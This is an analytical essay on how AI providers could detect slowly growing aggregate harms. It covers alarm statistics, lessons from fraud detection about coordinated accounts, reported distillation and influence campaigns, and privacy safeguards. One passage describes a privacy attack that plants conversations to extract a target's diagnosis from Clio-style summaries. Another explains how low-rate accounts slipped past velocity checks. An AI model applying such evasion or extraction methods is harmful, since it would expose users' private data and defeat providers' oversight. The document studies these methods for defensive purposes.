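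Some harms require more precise data on when requests were made than others. A weekly count is enough for an office with a backlog of several months, but a million people could all ask about the same company's shares in one afternoon. Google's two weeks of data, added together, would not distinguish that afternoon from requests spread evenly over the two weeks.

The embeddings that discovery systems already compute can also measure similarity. If a provider scales the embeddings of n letters to length 1 and adds them up to get a total S, the average similarity between two different letters is

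(|S|² − n) / [n (n − 1)]

where |S| is the length of the total. The result is 1 if all the letters have the same embedding and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. For 1,000 letters whose total has a length of 900, it is 0.81. The provider can keep a running total and delete the individual embeddings. But 0.81 is hard to interpret by itself, because parking appeals resembled one another long before AI, and an analyst would need the same figure for letters from an ordinary week.

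## Setting baselines and deciding when to raise an alarm

Figures from ordinary weeks give an analyst a baseline, but some alarms work without one. A smoke alarm goes off whenever there is smoke, because a house normally has none. But a large bank loses money to card fraud every day, so an alarm triggered by any fraud would ring constantly. Banks instead compare their fraud losses with the usual level and act when losses exceed a limit set in advance, called a tolerance.

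Many aggregate harms, like card fraud, are always present at some level. In any large set, some reviews will always be useless, and many courts always have a backlog. An alarm for this kind of harm has to respond to changes in its level.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention. An analyst applies eight criteria in order. The analyst first checks whether AI was a cause, whether the incident is within scope, and whether it is on a short list that always requires escalation, such as the theft of a model's weights. The analyst then looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judges how severe the harm is. The last three criteria cover spread across borders, permanent damage that affects other countries, and near misses.

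The criteria rated five of the ten incidents "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". They worked well for sudden events, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. The two cumulative cases, the faked images and the psychological harm to chatbot users, reached "escalate" only when incidents were grouped. EU rules already require financial firms to group related computer failures in this way. The test used incidents that people were already worried about, so it gives little idea of how often the criteria would raise a false alarm in an ordinary month.

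Psychological harm from chatbots is continuous and worldwide, so it always meets the criterion for spread. If meeting that criterion is enough to trigger escalation, the alarm is always on and people learn to ignore it, but if it isn't enough, a serious harm never gets attention. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the useful trigger is an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution.

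With parking appeals, the rate changes when more people ask for help with an appeal. Severity changes when the number of requests stays the same but the typical appeal grows from two pages to six. Distribution changes when the national total stays the same but half of the appeals start going to a single office. A monitor that tracked only the national total would catch the first change and miss the other two.

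Gomez and colleagues propose that providers work towards this kind of monitoring by first agreeing on categories of harm, then measuring them continuously, and only then setting tolerances. A tolerance could limit sudden spikes, sustained increases over a set period, or the level of a particular harm.

### A snapshot is not yet monitoring

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was over half a million people. Gomez and colleagues say the figure also covers suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counted signs of suicidal planning separately, at 0.15%. This mistake shows why they are right to put agreed categories first.

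The 0.07% is a single measurement, so it can't show whether the share is rising or how much it varies from week to week. A second measurement would help only if OpenAI used the same method, and OpenAI warns that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable. Small changes in method have a large effect on a figure this small. If a new version of the detector wrongly flagged one more user in every 10,000, then even with no change in anyone's health, the figure would rise from 0.07% to 0.08%, an apparent increase of about 80,000 people.

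Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to monitoring. It used Clio to find Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the study does not attribute the increase to them, because the mix of people who give feedback may also have changed. A baseline for all users would need a random sample of conversations.

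### More harm or more use?

Even with a perfect detector, an analyst has to decide whether to track the total amount of harm or the amount per use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often that use does harm.

Their main example is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore grew by about two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

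Both shares are probably much too high, because they rely on failure rates from OpenAI's tests with especially difficult conversations, which OpenAI cautions do not represent ordinary use. If the exaggeration is the same in both years, it cancels out when an analyst compares them. The share helps show whether chatbots are becoming safer, but the total matters more to someone running a crisis line or most other shared resources, such as a parking office.

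Using incident reports would have produced a much stranger result. When Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for the same harm, the count rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase comes from two entries about large numbers of conversations or chatbots rather than single victims. One was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a company's decision to publish a figure looked like a huge rise in harm.

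### Adding up small deviations

Suppose a provider classifies a random sample of a million requests every week, and one category normally makes up 1% of them, or 10,000. If demand for that category then rises by 5%, the weekly average becomes 10,500.

Sampling error alone gives the weekly count a standard deviation of only about 100, so by that measure a rise of 500 is five standard deviations. But demand also varies from week to week because of holidays, deadlines and news. If the standard deviation of this variation is 10% of the normal level, or 1,000, the same rise is only half a standard deviation. An analyst who allowed only for sampling error and set the alarm at three standard deviations above normal would get an alarm in 38% of ordinary weeks. A larger sample would not help, because it reduces only the sampling error.

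Setting the alarm at three standard deviations of the real variation, or 13,000 requests, reduces false alarms to one every 740 weeks. But detecting the 5% rise would then take about 160 weeks on average, because the rule uses only one week's count at a time.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the weeks together. Let zₙ be the number of standard deviations by which week n is above the baseline. The running total is

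Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is a small amount that the analyst subtracts every week. It stops chance variation from building up, and the total goes back to zero whenever it would become negative. With an allowance of 0.25, five weeks might look like this:

| Week | Requests | Standard deviations above baseline | After the allowance | Running total |
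|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,900 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 9,500 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 11,300 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 10,700 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 10,200 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 1.45 |

If nothing has changed, the allowance lowers the total by 0.25 a week on average, so the total stays near zero. After a 5% rise, the average week is 0.5 standard deviations above the baseline, so the total climbs by about 0.25 a week. In the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that the best allowance is half the rise one wants to detect. No other test with the same false-alarm rate detects a rise of that size faster on average.

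The statistical software company SAS publishes tables of how long the test takes to raise an alarm. With a threshold of 8, it detects the 5% rise after an average of 29 weeks and gives a false alarm about once every 740 weeks. The single-week rule gives false alarms about as often but takes more than five times as long to detect the rise. The week after the running total was last at zero is a rough estimate of when the rise began.

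### Five thousand categories at once

A provider that watches 5,000 categories in this way will get about seven false alarms a week. If one category a week really changes, only about one alarm in eight will be genuine, and the people who check the alarms may soon stop taking them seriously.

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. The table shows the average number of weeks to an alarm at three thresholds. The first two columns of results come from SAS, and the third contains approximations, mostly calculated with a formula that Bourazas gives.

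| | Threshold 8 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 19.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% rise | 29 | 37 | 75 |
| 10% rise | 11 | 14 | 27 |
| 20% rise | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 40% rise | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| False alarms across 5,000 categories | 7 a week | 2.4 a week | 1 a year |

The highest threshold cuts false alarms from about 350 a year to one, but detection takes two to three times as long. That delay is acceptable for large surges, since a 40% rise, like the one from 1,000 to 1,400 parking appeals, would take six weeks to detect instead of three. It is too long for small surges, which can take 75 weeks to detect.

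Watching fewer categories also reduces false alarms. If the provider chose 100 categories linked to services with little spare capacity, it could keep the threshold at 8 and expect a false alarm about every seven weeks. But the provider might leave out the category that matters.

Explaining more of the variation works even better. Suppose an analyst can predict some of the ups and downs from the season and the calendar, which reduces the unexplained variation from 10% to 5%. The same rise is now one standard deviation. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the SAS tables give an average of 10 weeks to detect it and 931 weeks between false alarms, so the test is faster and more reliable.

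Predictions also help when busy weeks tend to follow one another. The published averages assume that weeks are independent. Bourazas gives an example in which half of each deviation carries over into the next period, and a test designed to give a false alarm every 200 periods gives one every 38. The usual solution is to predict each week from the ones before it and run the test on the prediction errors. But a baseline that keeps adjusting to recent weeks can hide a gradual rise. If a provider recalculates it every month, growth of 1% a month will always look normal, even though the level is nearly 13% higher after a year. The provider should also compare each month with a fixed period in the past.

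Combining related categories makes a rise across all of them easier to detect. If ten equal-sized categories vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10%, their total has a standard deviation of about 3.2%. A 5% rise in all ten is then 1.6 standard deviations instead of half of one. The combined alarm comes much sooner but doesn't show which categories have changed.

Statisticians who run many tests often limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are not real. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this does not work for a monitor that runs indefinitely and sometimes gives false alarms. Even if nothing ever changes, an alarm will eventually go off, and every change an analyst reports at that moment will be false. Continually raising the threshold is one possible response,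 but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that a late change may then take very long to detect.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error in proportion to how long the monitoring is expected to last. If an analyst expects to monitor for 100 weeks and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1% per week. Their method also requires less evidence for each category when several change together. If ten do, each needs a tenth of the evidence it would need if it changed alone.

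### How much delay is acceptable

The right balance between speed and false alarms depends on what is at risk. For an office close to capacity, where even a small rise in requests sharply increases waiting times, 29 weeks is a long time to wait for a warning. A shopping site can probably wait that long to learn that its reviews have got slightly worse. For advice about shares, a provider would need hourly counts and an alarm for a single extreme hour. It could run that alarm alongside a CUSUM, which is better at detecting slow changes.

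The alarm threshold has to depend on how much disruption the affected resource can tolerate, because no statistical test can determine whether a change matters. Recipe requests could double without hurting anyone, while a 5% rise in another category could overwhelm a busy office. Gomez and colleagues cite the Bank of England's operational resilience rules, which require financial firms to decide in advance when disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. For a parking office, that point might be a four-week wait.

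A fixed tolerance also compensates for a weakness of baselines, which treat whatever was happening when measurement began as normal. If half a million people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania every week, an alarm that responded only to change would not go off while the number held steady. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will set their own baselines if nobody agrees on common ones. A company that began measuring after a bad year would then have an easier standard to meet than one that began earlier.

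### When the signal drifts: Google Flu Trends

A provider's count of requests is only an indirect measure of what happens at the office. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, shows how such a measure can go wrong. It used people's searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates were available in about a day, compared with one to two weeks for official figures. To build it, engineers compared the 50 million most common searches with several years of official figures and kept the 45 that matched best.

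Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, checked Google Flu Trends' estimates against official figures for ten flu seasons. Their baseline varied with the time of year, so that a week in January did not count as abnormal just for being in January. They dated the start of a flu season to the first of several consecutive weeks above the baseline's upper 95% limit. Google's national estimates explained 91% of the variation in the official figures for the years used to build the model, but only 64% in live use.

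In spring 2009, Google's model missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic. Flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of visits, but the model estimated 1.5%, and its estimates never stayed above the limit long enough to count as an outbreak. The engineers had chosen which searches to count based on ordinary winter epidemics, and a new virus in April did not fit that pattern. Google then revised the model, but the new version overestimated flu in the winter of 2012–13. It put the peak at 10.6% instead of 6.1%, and the start of the season eight weeks too early.

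Olson and colleagues suggest that changes in how people searched may have been part of the problem. Google was also changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which could increase searches about flu even when flu itself had not increased. Stefansen (2014) explains in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that Google retrained the model only once a year, after the season was over, so it could not correct itself during a season.

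From late 2014, Google's flu model took in official figures during the season. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), Google announced that it would stop running its own website and let research institutions use the data. The searches did contain useful information. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) describes ARGO, a later model that estimates flu accurately by combining searches with past flu activity.

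An AI provider's counts could drift in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people a week draft a parking appeal with an assistant and 700 of them send it. The provider then adds a button that offers an appeal whenever someone uploads a photo of a ticket. Drafts might double to 2,000 while the number of appeals sent rises only to 770. A provider that still assumed that 70% of drafts get sent would expect 1,400 appeals and wrongly warn the office of a large increase. To prevent this, it would have to compare its draft counts with the office's figures regularly after setting up the monitor.

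### Checking an alarm before acting on it

English hospitals have long experience of following up this kind of alarm. Researchers at Imperial College London run CUSUM tests on deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, which manage public hospitals, and adjust for each patient's risk of dying (*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*). The threshold gives each test a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 12 months (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018, *National hospital mortality surveillance system*). With more than 16,000 tests, chance should produce roughly 16 alarms a year. The actual number was about 90, so most of them were probably not due to chance.

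Even when an alarm reflects something real, the cause may not be bad care. Researchers reviewed each alarm before deciding whether to notify the trust, and withheld about a quarter, for instance because the expected number of deaths was very small. England's care regulator then decided which alerts to pursue. For 154 alerts that it pursued from 2011 to 2013, the trusts usually reviewed patients' notes, typically 24 sets. They found care that could be improved in 69% of investigations and problems with how staff had coded diagnoses in 50%. In 14%, coding was the only problem. A quarter of the investigations found failings that might have affected patients' outcomes.

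The 69% is hard to interpret because Cecil and colleagues had no comparison group. Someone who carefully read 24 sets of notes at a hospital without an alert might also find something to improve. The process was also slow. Letters reached the trust a median of 15 weeks after deaths crossed the threshold, and investigations that included patients' notes typically took a year.

A provider could rule out many false alarms much faster by checking its own records first. If the running total was last at zero the week engineers installed a new classification model, the new model is the most likely explanation for the alarm, as coding errors were in some hospitals. A new button or a change in the sample could also cause a false alarm.

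If the provider finds no such cause, it needs the office's figures for appeals received, their length and the backlog. If drafts have risen but appeals received have not, users may just be asking for more versions of each letter. If both have risen but the wait is still within the tolerance, the provider should keep watching, because a backlog takes time to build. If the wait has passed the tolerance, someone needs to act. The office's figures can't show who is behind the rise, because 400 extra appeals lengthen the queue by the same amount whether they come from 400 drivers or from one company with 400 accounts.

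## Telling coordinated abuse from independent users: lessons from fraud detection

If one company is behind the 400 extra appeals, a provider can end the surge by closing that company's accounts, but if 400 drivers are behind them, there is no single actor to stop. Banks, email services and social networks have long had to distinguish one person acting many times from many people acting once, and they mostly do it by counting the same events in several ways.

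### Cards, cash and email

Card issuers use velocity checks, which count the payments on a card over a short period and compare the count with the cardholder's habits. If someone who usually pays for groceries twice a day makes six payments in ten minutes, the bank may block the card, although no single payment looks wrong. Banks also count payments by device, address and shop. If 50 cards each make one payment from the same phone in an hour, the phone's total is very unusual.

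An AI provider could likewise count parking appeals by payment card or internet connection as well as by account. If one card pays for 400 accounts, they probably don't belong to 400 independent users. A shared connection is weaker evidence of coordination, since people using a public library's internet all share one.

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and since 1987 they have also had to add up smaller ones. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that they total more than $10,000 paid in, or paid out, in one business day. Three deposits of $4,000 on the same day therefore trigger a report if the bank knows that one person made them at different branches, or that three waiters made them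 for the same restaurant. Splitting a sum to avoid a report is illegal, and the website PolicyRisk gives several deposits of $9,500 as an example. A bank that suspects this must file a suspicious activity report, which it also uses for other signs of crime.

Banks have to add up transactions both by the person who makes them and by the person who benefits. Two banks told GAO they would prefer to count only by the person who benefits. If an AI provider counted parking appeals that way, it would miss a claims company that writes for 400 customers, because each customer benefits from only one letter. But the company may be doing nothing wrong if the provider's rules would have allowed it to draft all the letters from one account.

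To add up small sums, a bank must identify people before it knows whether they will reach the limit. Some banks record everyone who handles cash, some start at $500, and three large ones record people only above $10,000. Banks can also group too many people in one report. One large bank had reports naming more than 750 parties, and investigators complained that reports covering unrelated people make the money harder to follow.

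Email filters count copies of a message across many recipients. Senders can vary the wording slightly, so a filter needs to recognise messages that are nearly the same. One method lists every run of three consecutive words in each message. If A and B are the lists for two messages, their similarity is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either. A message of 102 words has 100 runs. Changing one word in the middle, such as the recipient's name, changes three of them, so the two versions share 97 runs out of 103 and have a similarity of 0.94. Two people who write independently will share very few.

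The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse, a mail filter, pools counts of matching messages from many mail servers. A high count shows only that somebody is sending bulk mail, which could be a newsletter, so the filter relies on its users to list the bulk senders they want to hear from.

For an AI provider, similar letters are even weaker evidence of coordination, because two strangers who ask the same model for a parking appeal may get nearly the same text. The provider would learn more by comparing what the users wrote, although all 400 drivers might have copied a prompt from the same neighbourhood group.

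### Accounts that move together

Social platforms look for accounts that post the same content, act at the same times, or share infrastructure such as devices or internet connections. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how investigators combine such evidence. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote comments criticising American tariffs and technology policy. On X, investigators found accounts that posted this material, and others that falsely claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. Accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them all without prompting from OpenAI.

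None of these facts would prove much alone, since many genuine users are new and have no followers. Content is especially weak evidence when the subject is a real controversy. For example, a second group of accounts in the same report complained that data centres raise household electricity bills, which many Americans sincerely believe. OpenAI also describes an X account that shared images used by a network it had exposed in 2025, but says this is not enough to connect the account to the network.

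Coincidences are more common than they seem. Suppose 467 accounts are behind a surge in appeals, and people opened them on random days over the past 1,000 days. Any two accounts have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing an opening day, but there are

467 × 466 / 2 = 108,811

pairs, so about 109 pairs will share one by chance. An investigator who treated every match as a link would find networks among complete strangers. Fifty accounts opened on one day would be much stronger evidence, because the average day has about half an account, though even this could happen if the provider launched a popular feature that day.

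### When a good test is usually wrong

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, and 10,000 of them are coordinated. A test catches 99% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If the provider runs the test on every account, it will flag 9,900 coordinated accounts and about 100,000 others, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts will be coordinated.

The reason is that coordinated accounts are so rare. If the test flags a share s of coordinated accounts and a share f of the others, then

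odds after a flag = odds before × s / f

Here s / f is 990, which is high, but the odds before the test were 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 10.

Tests that do well in a laboratory can be useless at this scale. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark designed to study it. They compare monitors of AI agents by how much misuse each catches while wrongly flagging up to 10% of harmless cases. An account test with a 10% false-positive rate would flag 10 million innocent users in this example.

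A second test can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table, the second test is run only on flagged accounts and is assumed to catch 99% of the coordinated ones, as the first did.

| | Coordinated accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 9,900 | 99,990 | 9% |
| Second test clears 99% of the innocent | 9,801 | about 1,000 | 91% |
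| Second test clears 70% of the innocent | 9,801 | about 30,000 | 25% |

The last row shows what might happen if both tests tend to flag the same innocent people. For example, students in one hall of residence share an internet connection, and they may all ask about the same essay the night before it is due. Tests for shared infrastructure and for timing could both flag them.

It also helps to wait for an alarm and then test the surge as a whole. Suppose one surge in five turns out to be coordinated. The test's flags, which were right 9% of the time before, would now be right more than 99% of the time. That figure is too optimistic because a surge of independent users often looks coordinated, since they may all be responding to the same deadline or news story. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of such surges, its flags would be right 71% of the time, which is enough to justify an investigation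 but not a mass ban.

### The cost of reporting too much

American banks have more to fear from missing a suspicious case than from reporting an innocent one, which may help explain how many reports they file. Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

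Investigators do use this material. In 88.6% of the cases that the tax agency's criminal investigators opened, the main subject appeared in at least one report of some kind. That figure doesn't measure the share of reports that help a case, but the FBI's figures in the same review allow a rough estimate. Across five kinds of investigation, FBI subjects appeared in about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the total. The share that proves useful must be higher, since 464 agencies can search the database and a report may matter years later.

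By GAO's direct count, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023, though some agencies also use copies on their own systems.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the reports have lost value four years in a row. Only 11.7% of the tax investigators' new cases began with one. That figure understates the reports' value, because a report can also help a case that began another way. Nobody knows in advance which report will matter, so police are reluctant to give any up. An earlier GAO study cites an estimate that doubling the reporting thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. Law enforcement agencies objected that this could harm their investigations.

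Some of the volume comes from the $10,000 threshold, which has never changed since it was set in 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. GAO calculates that adjusting it for inflation would have removed at least 90% of cash reports every year since 2014. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML* (Roland, 2026) describes renewed pressure in July to raise it. A limit on parking appeals would also go out of date if the office hired more staff and nobody revised the limit.

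Banks also have little reason to file fewer reports. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. Large banks told GAO that they rarely exempted low-risk customers from cash reports, because exemptions took longer, cost more and carried a greater risk of breaking the rules than filing the reports did. An AI provider that faced fines for missing a network but no penalty for banning the wrong people would probably ban users too readily.

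The harm to innocent customers is harder to measure. American law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, so if the bank then closes the account, the customer may never learn why. FinCEN's review counts searches, arrests and convictions, but not closed accounts.

AI providers' figures on appeals are a little more informative. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, compared with 1.45 million in the previous six months, as given in the January edition. From January to June, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover bans for every reason, including coordination.

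About 11% of appeals succeeded, which probably overstates the share of bans that were mistaken, because someone with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. Only 0.4% of all bans were reversed, which is probably an underestimate, because some people banned by mistake just switch to a competitor. Anthropic could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed.

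### Networks that AI providers have removed

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Google (2026) describes how it disabled accounts tied to malicious activity and how private companies frequently tried to copy its models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In one typical prompt, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. That prompt is harmless by itself, but the pattern became clear when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek also shared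 payment methods and sent synchronized requests.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gave enough detail about three of them to work out how active each account was.

| Company | Accounts | Requests | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Busiest day | About 860 |
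| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

A velocity check on single accounts would have caught Alibaba's accounts but not Moonshot's, because six requests a day is normal for a person who uses an assistant at work. Moonshot's traffic would also have passed a check of its content. Anthropic found that Moonshot was forwarding questions from its own customers, who thought a Moonshot model was answering them. Anyone who read the questions would have correctly concluded that they came from many unrelated people, even though the accounts sending them were under common direction.

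A single account can also serve many people. One that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The number of accounts can therefore be higher or lower than the number of people. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. This is a milder first step than an immediate ban, like the graduated sanctions that many communities use to protect shared resources. It still burdens innocent users, some of whom may have no suitable document or may not want to send one to an AI company.

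Coordination can itself be the reason for a ban. Tamkin and colleagues describe many accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic does not generally remove an account for a single violation of that kind, but it removed these because the accounts were coordinated.

In another case, an investigator could not have found the harm even from the full set of conversations without knowing something about the business behind them. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 people exchanged messages with more than 4,700 characters played by Claude. Anthropic explains that Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and that no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

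Outside evidence often starts an investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says a lead from WhatsApp led to the discovery of a scam network in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that such activity is rarely limited to one platform. American securities regulators can use the Consolidated Audit Trail to follow orders across brokers and exchanges, but AI providers have no comparable record.

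These reports can't show how accurate the providers' methods are. They describe networks that investigators found and were willing to publicise, and Anthropic says its cases are notable examples rather than typical misuse. To calculate an error rate, an outsider would also need to know how many suspected networks turned out to be unconnected people.

### Surges without a culprit

Banks regularly learn which of their card fraud alarms were right, because cardholders dispute payments and the banks investigate. They can then adjust their detection software. Investigators rarely get this kind of confirmation elsewhere. A surge of parking appeals written with AI, for example, doesn't provide it, because no single letter is harmful on its own.

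The law also settles many questions for a bank. Splitting a deposit to avoid a report is an offence even if the money was legally obtained, so the bank doesn't have to work out whether the deposit caused harm. Drivers, by contrast, have a right to appeal no matter how many others appeal that week.

A fraud investigation can end when someone identifies the culprit. If the provider finds no culprit behind a surge, the users may be independent, or the investigators may have missed a network. A test that finds no coordination is stronger evidence of independence if it catches more of the coordinated surges. Suppose again that one surge in five is coordinated. If the test catches 99% of coordinated surges, a clean result lowers the chance of coordination from 20% to about 0.3%. If it catches only half, the chance is still about 11%.

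The provider can do better by looking for signs that the users are independent. Real drivers have tickets from different days and streets, and different excuses. They opened their accounts at different times and also use them for recipes, homework and holiday plans. The surge may have begun a week after the city introduced a new parking zone. Fraudsters change their behaviour when they learn what investigators look for, but drivers with genuine tickets have no reason to hide, so these signs should remain useful. But checking them means looking through the account histories of hundreds of people who have probably done nothing wrong.

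## Protecting privacy in cross-user monitoring

When people ask for help with a parking appeal, their account histories may show where they live, why they were late and what medicine they were collecting. Some people question whether a provider should build tools to examine these histories at all.

### A duty to look

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI developers have a duty to know about harms they could detect. The argument draws on the law of fiduciaries, such as trustees, who make decisions for someone who can't easily check them. Lange thinks developers are in a similar position when people use an assistant for months, because developers control its behaviour and memory, users can't inspect either, and the product's design invites users to rely on it.

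A fiduciary has to make competent decisions, which includes finding out what those decisions require. A trustee who never looks at the trust's accounts is at fault even if no money is missing. Lange argues that a developer who could detect a slowly growing harm but doesn't look is likewise at fault, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. If the developer says monitoring would cost too much, reviewers with no commercial ties to the developer should be able to check its figures and publish what they find.

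The case against cross-user monitoring starts from Lange's concession that the duty to know is also a form of power over users, because a developer must observe users more closely to detect what they can't. A system built to find parking appeals could just as easily find people who are planning a strike. Governments can demand the results, and thieves can steal them. Courts can also demand access to the underlying chats. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times.

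Lange argues that a developer's duty to know about a harm depends on why it can't see that harm. Choosing a design to protect users' privacy legitimately limits what the developer has to know, but choosing it in order to stay ignorant evades the duty. This test is hard to apply because the same encryption serves both purposes and the developer writes the documents that explain the choice.

Other critics object to the fiduciary idea itself. According to Lange, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 against treating digital platforms as fiduciaries because the platforms' interests conflict with their users' by design, the duties would be hard to enforce at scale, and the label might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by applying the idea only to assistants that people use over long periods, and by offering it as an addition to regulation.

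A more basic difficulty for aggregate harm is that Lange's duties are owed to users, and the examples are harms to users, such as delusions and dependency. Most of the people waiting for a decision from the parking office may never have used the assistant. A driver who gets a good letter has benefited, so loyalty to that driver is no reason to warn the office and might be a reason not to. A duty to look for harm to outsiders would need another basis, such as the ordinary duty not to contribute to foreseeable damage.

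Much depends, then, on how much a provider can learn about a pattern without learning about the people in it.

### Minimum group sizes and redaction

Clio uses the two simplest protections, which are to publish nothing about groups below a minimum size and to redact names, addresses and similar details automatically.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether summaries of grouped conversations leak private details when there are no safeguards. Mehta invented 3,000 conversations and planted recognisable strings, such as fake email addresses, in about 60% of them. Software grouped the conversations by topic and described each group by quoting from it. Of the 52 groups that contained planted strings, 50 (96.2%) leaked at least one. Mehta then withheld every group with fewer than 25 conversations and used a program to blank out anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode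 or a planted string. The leaks stopped, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

The first result is expected, because a summary that quotes users will repeat whatever they wrote. It doesn't apply to Clio, which describes groups without quoting users. The second result is too favourable, because the program was set up to recognise the form of the planted strings. As Mehta points out, pattern matching would miss a description that identifies someone without naming them. The minimum of 25 applies to conversations, which could all come from one person. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts.

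*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) examines an attack in which an outsider adds conversations to the data and reads the published summaries to learn one person's diagnosis. The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. The 100 targets were invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, from which a language model could guess the disease 22% of the time.

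The table shows how often a cautious version of the attack, which gave no answer when its confidence was low, extracted a disease from the summaries.

| Models used in the copy of Clio | Targets with an answer | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

Clio's prompts were not designed for the models behind the 65% figure, so the Claude figure is more relevant to Anthropic. The attack also works less often on larger collections. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, but only 2% among 100,000. Those answers were still all correct, and a 2% chance of exposing a diagnosis is high for a system that is supposed to reveal none.

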